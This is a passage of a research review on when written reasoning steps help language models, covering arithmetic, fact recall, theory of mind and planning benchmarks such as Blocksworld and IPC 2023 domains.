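Llama's programs gave the right answer to 80.3% of GSM8K problems when an interpreter ran them. When the model had to state its program's result immediately, it was right only 19.6% of the time. It could evidently formalize most of the problems but usually could not do the arithmetic without writing it down. This is strong evidence that written steps help with word problems mainly by letting the model carry out the calculations.

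Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver, a program that computes answers from formal input. It is universal because a model can write steps for any question in words, whereas a solver needs correct code or logic. But the model makes mistakes that a solver would not, especially when the steps are hard to carry out. On ordinary GSM8K, the interpreter beat chain of thought for only one of the four models. On GSM8K-Hard, which uses larger numbers, it did so for all four, by 18 to 26 points.

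The results on logic are less consistent. On simple deductions from ContextHub, a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 44.3% with direct answering, 56.2% when it translated the problem into formal logic and then answered immediately, and 59.2% with chain of thought. Most of the gain came with formalization alone. A theorem prover running the model's logic reached 90.7%. But on FOLIO, where the premises use more natural language, the prover did worse than chain of thought for all four models. Between 17% and 47% of the formalizations failed to run and were replaced with random guesses. The advice to use a solver where one exists therefore only works if the model can write valid input for it.

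### Recalling a fact

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning models do better on questions that need one remembered fact when they write a trace. If steps helped only with execution, they should not help with such questions. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with the trace switched on and off, and without access to search. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, one of their two tests, are single-hop, meaning they require one fact and no chain of inference. One such question is what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington.

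The trace improved accuracy for every model on both tests. It also improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. This advantage persisted, and often grew, as k rose to 100, so the trace led to correct answers that the model hardly ever reached without it, rather than only making likely answers more likely. Questions labelled as complex gained no more than simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

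Gekhman and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is the extra computation from generating a longer text. To test it, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 20.6% with reasoning off, 26.2% with this filler, and 27.9% with real traces, though the last figure comes from a set with 25 fewer questions. A single "Let me think." worked less well than the repeated version, so the benefit did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

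Reasoning models may have learned to use the extra tokens, which could explain why filler helped them when rows of dots did not help LaMDA in the 2022 experiment. LaMDA had no training in writing long traces. Filler stopped helping reasoning models beyond about 2,000 tokens, and over many attempts it never matched a real trace.

The other mechanism is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and did much better than meaningless text of the same length. For example, the model misidentified the tenth king of Nepal without a trace but answered correctly when given a list of the earlier kings. This example is less persuasive than the overall result on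 2,000 questions, because going through kings in order is close to counting, which is a symbolic task.

False facts in a trace hurt recall, as expected if true facts help it. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces containing only true facts led to correct answers, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question. The content of these traces therefore matters, whereas the small maze models learned equally well from traces of the wrong maze.

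Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked at whether the model had stored the fact at all. Using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they counted a fact as stored if the model, without reasoning, could supply it when given the passage that came before it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band first played at that club. In reasoning models, a trace recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not known, and at most 20% of those that were not stored. This fits the idea that traces help models retrieve facts they have already stored. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

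Sprague and colleagues may have missed this effect because all their knowledge tests were multiple-choice. A model that sees the correct answer among the options only has to recognize it. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were harder than direct ones when models had to produce the answer, but generally not when they could choose it from a list. But the models also differed, and nobody has yet separated the effect of question format from that of training models to reason.

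### Tasks where a trace does little or does harm

*To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers a broad range of mental states, but worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which asks what one character thinks another believes, up to four levels deep. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 72.9% with reasoning and 67.4% without it on ToMBench, but 64.8% with reasoning and 70.5% without it on ToMATO.

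Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning is itself harmful here. On HiToM, the reasoning model o3's score fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. But they limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered around that length, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Many of those errors may be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%, but this would be expected whether the problem was long reasoning or the output limit.

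A reasoning trace can also fail to help on clearly symbolic tasks. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on operations such as counting letters and recognizing palindromes. With no demonstrations, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four demonstrations, reasoning lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%, mostly because the model rejected real palindromes. Reasoning therefore hurt this model on palindromes only when combined with demonstrations. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on four tasks it already did nearly perfectly.

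### What survives of the 2024 claim

Asking for steps matters much less than it used to, because reasoning models write them anyway. In 2022, a phrase similar to "think step-by-step" more than quadrupled GPT-3's accuracy on MultiArith. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. The models' recall of facts improved by an average of 0.8 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, three of the models lost between 0.5 and 1 point and GPT-5.2 gained 1.2.

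Written steps still seem to help most with mathematics, although the evidence from reasoning models is thin. Ma and Hewitt found that a reasoning trace raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 25.9% to 80.9% on MATH, from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA, and from 24.6% to 30.7% on questions from Google searches. But Olmo-3-7B gained about 14 points on both MATH and TriviaQA. It scored 71.6% on MATH with its trace switched off, probably because it worked through the problems in its visible reply, so the comparison understates what steps contribute.

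Some of the imbalance may come from training. Developers have mostly used mathematics and code for reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answers. When Ma and Hewitt instead rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions, its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and it also improved on other factual tests. The reasoning in its traces did not look any better, and often the model just reached the right answer sooner. So a small gain from written steps on one type of task in 2024 does not show that they can never help with it.

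Prompted steps therefore still appear to help mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks, and in arithmetic they help with execution. This explanation does not cover factual recall, which has no calculation to execute. But the comparison with tools may apply more widely than Sprague and colleagues suggested. A search engine can look up the year of Pennington's induction, much as an interpreter can divide 48 by 1.2. A model without either tool has to rely on what it can compute or remember while writing.

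## Whether demonstrated procedures carry over to larger planning problems

A worked procedure in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on simple block-stacking problems from 4% to 59%, but the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the demonstrations. Stechly and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models match patterns in the demonstrations rather than learning the procedure. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because a fairly general procedure worked almost as well as a narrow one. Reasoning models have since solved far larger planning problems, but there is no sign that they got their methods from the prompt.

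Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given start to a goal. It suits this question better than GSM8K does because researchers can make a planning problem larger without changing the method that solves it, and a program can check every answer.

### Stacking three blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test in planning research. A hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down on the table, or stack it on another block. The hand holds one block at a time and can only take a block that has nothing on top of it.

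Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and C on A. B has to be the base, because the goal does not place it on anything. The plan is to pick up A, stack it on B, pick up C, and stack it on A. If C goes onto A first, the hand can no longer pick up A.

Stechly and colleagues call this a table-to-stack problem because every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The same method works for any number of blocks n and takes 2(n − 1) actions, so a stack of 20 blocks takes 38 actions.

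The researchers checked a model's plan by translating it into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and running it through a validator called VAL. A plan passes if each action is allowed when it happens and the goal holds at the end.

### From general advice to a narrow recipe

Stechly and colleagues wrote prompts at several levels of generality. The most general was zero-shot CoT, followed by a "progression proof", a format that would suit any planning problem. For each action, the rationale gives the current state, the reason the action is allowed, and the resulting state. This proves that a plan is legal but doesn't include a method for finding one.

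A more specific prompt demonstrated an algorithm that solves any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table, then building the required stacks from the bottom up. The resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. The stacking prompt left out the first step, and its demonstrations used two and three blocks that started on the table and had to be stacked. The narrowest prompt covered only stacks in alphabetical order, where a model just has to place the block with the next letter each time.

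They compared most of these prompts on the same 261 table-to-stack problems, with stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. The percentages below are accuracy rates.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no demonstrations | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General Blocksworld demonstrations, no rationales | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
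| General Blocksworld algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Table-to-stack demonstrations, no rationales | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

GPT-4 reached only 8.8% accuracy with table-to-stack demonstrations that had no rationales, so nearly all of the stacking prompt's gain came from the written steps. Accuracy dropped steeply as the stacks grew. A program following the demonstrated method would have solved every problem, as the classical planner Fast Downward did.

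Some of the method did carry over to taller stacks, though. The stacking demonstrations use at most three blocks. If the test problems were spread roughly evenly across heights from 3 to 20, most of the stacks GPT-4 built correctly were taller than any in its prompt.

Stechly and colleagues' results contradict their statement that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near this improvement. The general algorithm achieved 86% of the stacking prompt's gain over direct answering with GPT-4 and 84% with GPT-4-Turbo. With Claude 3 Opus, it beat the stacking prompt by more than 12 points. The general algorithm's demonstrations begin with blocks already stacked, so the models also had to work out that they could skip the dismantling. The progression proof barely helped GPT-4 and more than halved Claude's score. Whether the rationale contains a method for choosing actions seems to matter more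 than how narrow the prompt is.

Another of their experiments supports their conclusion better. They tested each prompt on the whole class of problems it was meant for and found meaningful gains only on the narrowest classes. The general algorithm helped the models build a stack from loose blocks but did not make them reliable on problems that required dismantling stacks first.

### Coins, letters and sums

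To find out whether the same thing happens outside planning, Stechly and colleagues built extendable versions of three familiar tasks and tested GPT-4-Turbo on them. The coin problems involved up to 28 people, each of whom flips the coin or leaves it alone. The last-letter problems had up to 20 words. The arithmetic problems were nested expressions with up to 29 operations, such as 2 / (4 − (9 − 6)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. In one version of the arithmetic test, the prompt stated this.

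| Prompt | Coin flips (%) | Last letters (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Arithmetic with the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 56.4 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 45.6 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 95.7 | 52.5 | 56.1 | 42.8 |
| Demonstrations with rationales | 98.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 69.3 |

In the first three columns, demonstrations did little better than "let's think step by step", or slightly worse. This fits the view that demonstrations mostly elicit a skill the model already has. So does the finding that demonstrations with incorrect reasoning lowered scores on coins and letters by only two or three points. The exception is the hinted arithmetic, where demonstrations did 26 points better.

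The procedure for coin flips carried over to longer problems very well. With Wei and colleagues' original prompt, the model made no errors with up to four people, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 people. Stechly and colleagues give this result little weight because the task requires little more than counting. But counting the flips and checking whether the total is even is still a procedure, and it worked on problems much longer than the demonstrations.

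On the last-letter task, chain-of-thought accuracy fell to the level of direct answering as the lists grew. The chain-of-thought answers still contained the right letters, though in the wrong order or number, and were closer to the correct string than direct answers were. Stechly and colleagues take this as evidence that the demonstrations changed only the style of the output. A model that follows the right procedure but loses track of its position in the list could equally produce these answers.

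The model's failure to learn the procedure is clearer in a variant of the task that required taking letter 1 from word 1, letter 2 from word 2, and so on. For "Analy Daniel" the answer is "aa". In a response in the paper's appendix, the model took those two letters, then went back to "Analy" for a third letter and "Daniel" for a fourth, and ended with "aaaiye". The problem was no longer than the two-word demonstration in the prompt, so length cannot explain the mistake.

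### Whether small errors add up

A model could fail on long problems because it never learned the procedure, or because it learned the procedure but sometimes makes a mistake. If it gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows.

Stechly and colleagues argue that accumulating errors cannot explain why models fail on long expressions in their arithmetic task. Only 118 calculations combine two digits from 1 to 9 and give another such digit, and all five models they tested got every one right. They conclude that the models failed because they had not learned the algorithm.

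The problem with this argument is that calculating a sum is only part of each step. In the demonstrated method, the model must also find the innermost bracket, copy out the whole expression with the result in its place, and decide whether it has finished. The test of 118 sums covers none of these other tasks, and copying gets harder as expressions get longer.

A fairly small error rate in the rest of each step would be enough to produce roughly the observed average accuracy of 50.4%. If a model got 95% of whole steps right, it would solve 60% of expressions with 10 operations and 23% of those with 29, and would average about 51% over all lengths from 1 to 29. Many different accuracy curves have the same average, so this match does not prove that errors accumulated, but it shows that they could have, despite the perfect scores on isolated sums. A better test would have the model carry out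 one complete step on expressions of various lengths.

The effect of the hint also suggests that execution was part of the problem. The hint that every result is a single digit adds nothing to the procedure, yet it raised accuracy with demonstrations by 19 points. The model may have used it to catch mistakes. Some of the gain could also come from better guessing, because the same hint improved direct answering by 21 points.

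*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) provides better evidence that models lose track. It tests demonstrations of a search that include dead ends and returns to earlier states. On a Blocksworld benchmark, GPT-4 scored 35% with ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations and 45% with search demonstrations. When the search demonstrations also restated the blocks' positions at regular intervals, it scored 82%, slightly above the 78% reported for people. On a package-delivery benchmark, the same change of prompt raised GPT-4's score from 14% with ordinary demonstrations to 80%.

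Restating the state after every action is not enough, because the progression proof did this and hardly helped. It may help only when the demonstrations also show how to search for a plan. The details of the search seem to matter little. On three other tasks, Sel and colleagues found that random search steps ending in a correct solution worked about as well as steps chosen by a person, much as traces from the wrong maze still worked in training. Their benchmark scores do not separate small problems from large ones, so it is unclear whether the gain would last as stacks grow.

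### Planning by reasoning models

Reasoning models now match good classical planners on hard problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validator VAL checked the plans.

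In a 2026 revision of the paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best of three classical planners, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, so the models could no longer get clues from words like "stack" or "truck". The change makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 dropped to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero. Each domain below has 45 tasks.

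| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches, with allergies) | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
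| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 16 | 15 | 31 |

Gemini had a narrow overall lead, but its results varied widely by domain. It did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Childsnack and Spanner. It solved about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu and was also well behind on Sokoban and Miconic.

Familiarity with the domains explains some of the result, but it can't be the main explanation. In its reasoning traces, Gemini often recognized scrambled versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. It never recognized the other four domains, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks across those four when they were scrambled.

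Corrêa and colleagues also stress that the language models need far more computing resources than classical planners, which usually solve these tasks within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run, and the language models use orders of magnitude more energy. Any valid plan counted as a solution in this comparison, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

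These results overturn the claim that language models cannot plan. They also make accumulating error seem less of a fixed barrier. A model that doesn't correct its mistakes as it goes would have to make fewer than one in 280 steps to have an even chance of getting 200 independent steps right. The models in this study produced a number of valid plans of more than 200 steps.

But the results are weak evidence on whether demonstrations teach algorithms. The prompt contained two solved examples, from the Gripper and Logistics domains, which were not among the eight tested. The examples gave finished plans without explaining how to find them. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks. Stechly and colleagues had to spell out this algorithm for GPT-4, but Gemini's prompt did not include it. Gemini must have learned it in training or worked it out while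 reasoning.

To test the original claim on such a model, researchers would need a procedure that the model has not already learned and cannot easily derive. They could demonstrate the procedure on small problems, then compare the model's accuracy on larger ones with and without the demonstrations.

### Valid plans and shortest plans

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro's plans were as short as possible on Blocksworld problems with many tall towers. The model had to uncover certain blocks in the towers and stack them in a given order. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

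In most of these problems, each target block sits in a different tower, which makes the length of the shortest plan easy to calculate:

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

T is the set of target blocks, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each target after the first. In one problem the goal is to put block 3, which lies under seven blocks, on block 16, which lies under three. Gemini found the shortest plan, which takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

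Gemini failed on most of the largest problems. It found a shortest plan for 16 of 33 problems when the number and height of the towers grew together, for 13 of 48 when only the height grew, and for 9 of 43 when the number of towers and targets grew. In the last group it also found five valid plans that were longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues write in their abstract that models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", which describes some of the problems Gemini solved.

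These problems also don't require a model to compare alternatives, because clearing each target and then stacking the targets in order always gives the shortest plan. When the researchers put two targets in each tower, the shortest plan sometimes required moving a block straight to its final place while clearing another. Gemini solved 18 of 50 such problems, only five of them optimally, and its plans were typically 25% to 35% too long.

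The classical planners did worse, but they had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa's study. This result therefore does not show that Gemini is better at finding short plans.

When the model succeeded, its reasoning trace grew steadily with the length of the shortest plan for the problem, at about 47 tokens per action. This is what one would expect if the model worked through the plan step by step in its trace, although Google releases only summaries of the traces.

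### Planning questions with reasoning on and off

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares reasoning with direct answering in smaller, open models of up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered questions about planning problems, such as which actions are possible now or where a proposed plan goes wrong. Qwen3.5-27B answered 47.8% correctly with reasoning off and 62.0% with it on. The demonstrations included rationales only when reasoning was on, so the gain cannot be attributed to the reasoning trace alone.

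Reasoning and larger models helped with questions about single actions and their effects but did little for questions about what can ever happen, such as naming an action that will never become possible. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B found the first faulty step in a plan 93.1% of the time but correctly named an action that could never become possible only 6.9% of the time.

On similar questions about facts that can never become true, the model scored 56.9%. Huang and colleagues raised this to 70.0% by giving it a complete list of the facts that could become true. When the model had to write a program to compute the answer, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described or searched the problem incorrectly. Models that failed to translate logic puzzles for a theorem prover had much the same difficulty.

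A model can be good at finding plans and still bad at establishing that something is impossible, because that requires ruling out every route. Finding a plan takes only one route to the goal, which a familiar method may supply.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports the same weakness in agents, systems that let a model act over many steps. The four models tested rarely recognized impossible tasks, even after a warning that some might be. They also failed on most problems with plans of only 2 to 30 actions, usually because they chose an action that was not allowed at that point. No prompting strategy fixed this, and the most expensive ones cost 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success.

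This need not conflict with Gemini's 245 solved tasks, since performance in the agent study depended mainly on the underlying model, and the models in Corrêa's study solved between 0 and 245 tasks. The agent study recommends adding a validator that blocks the agent's illegal actions.
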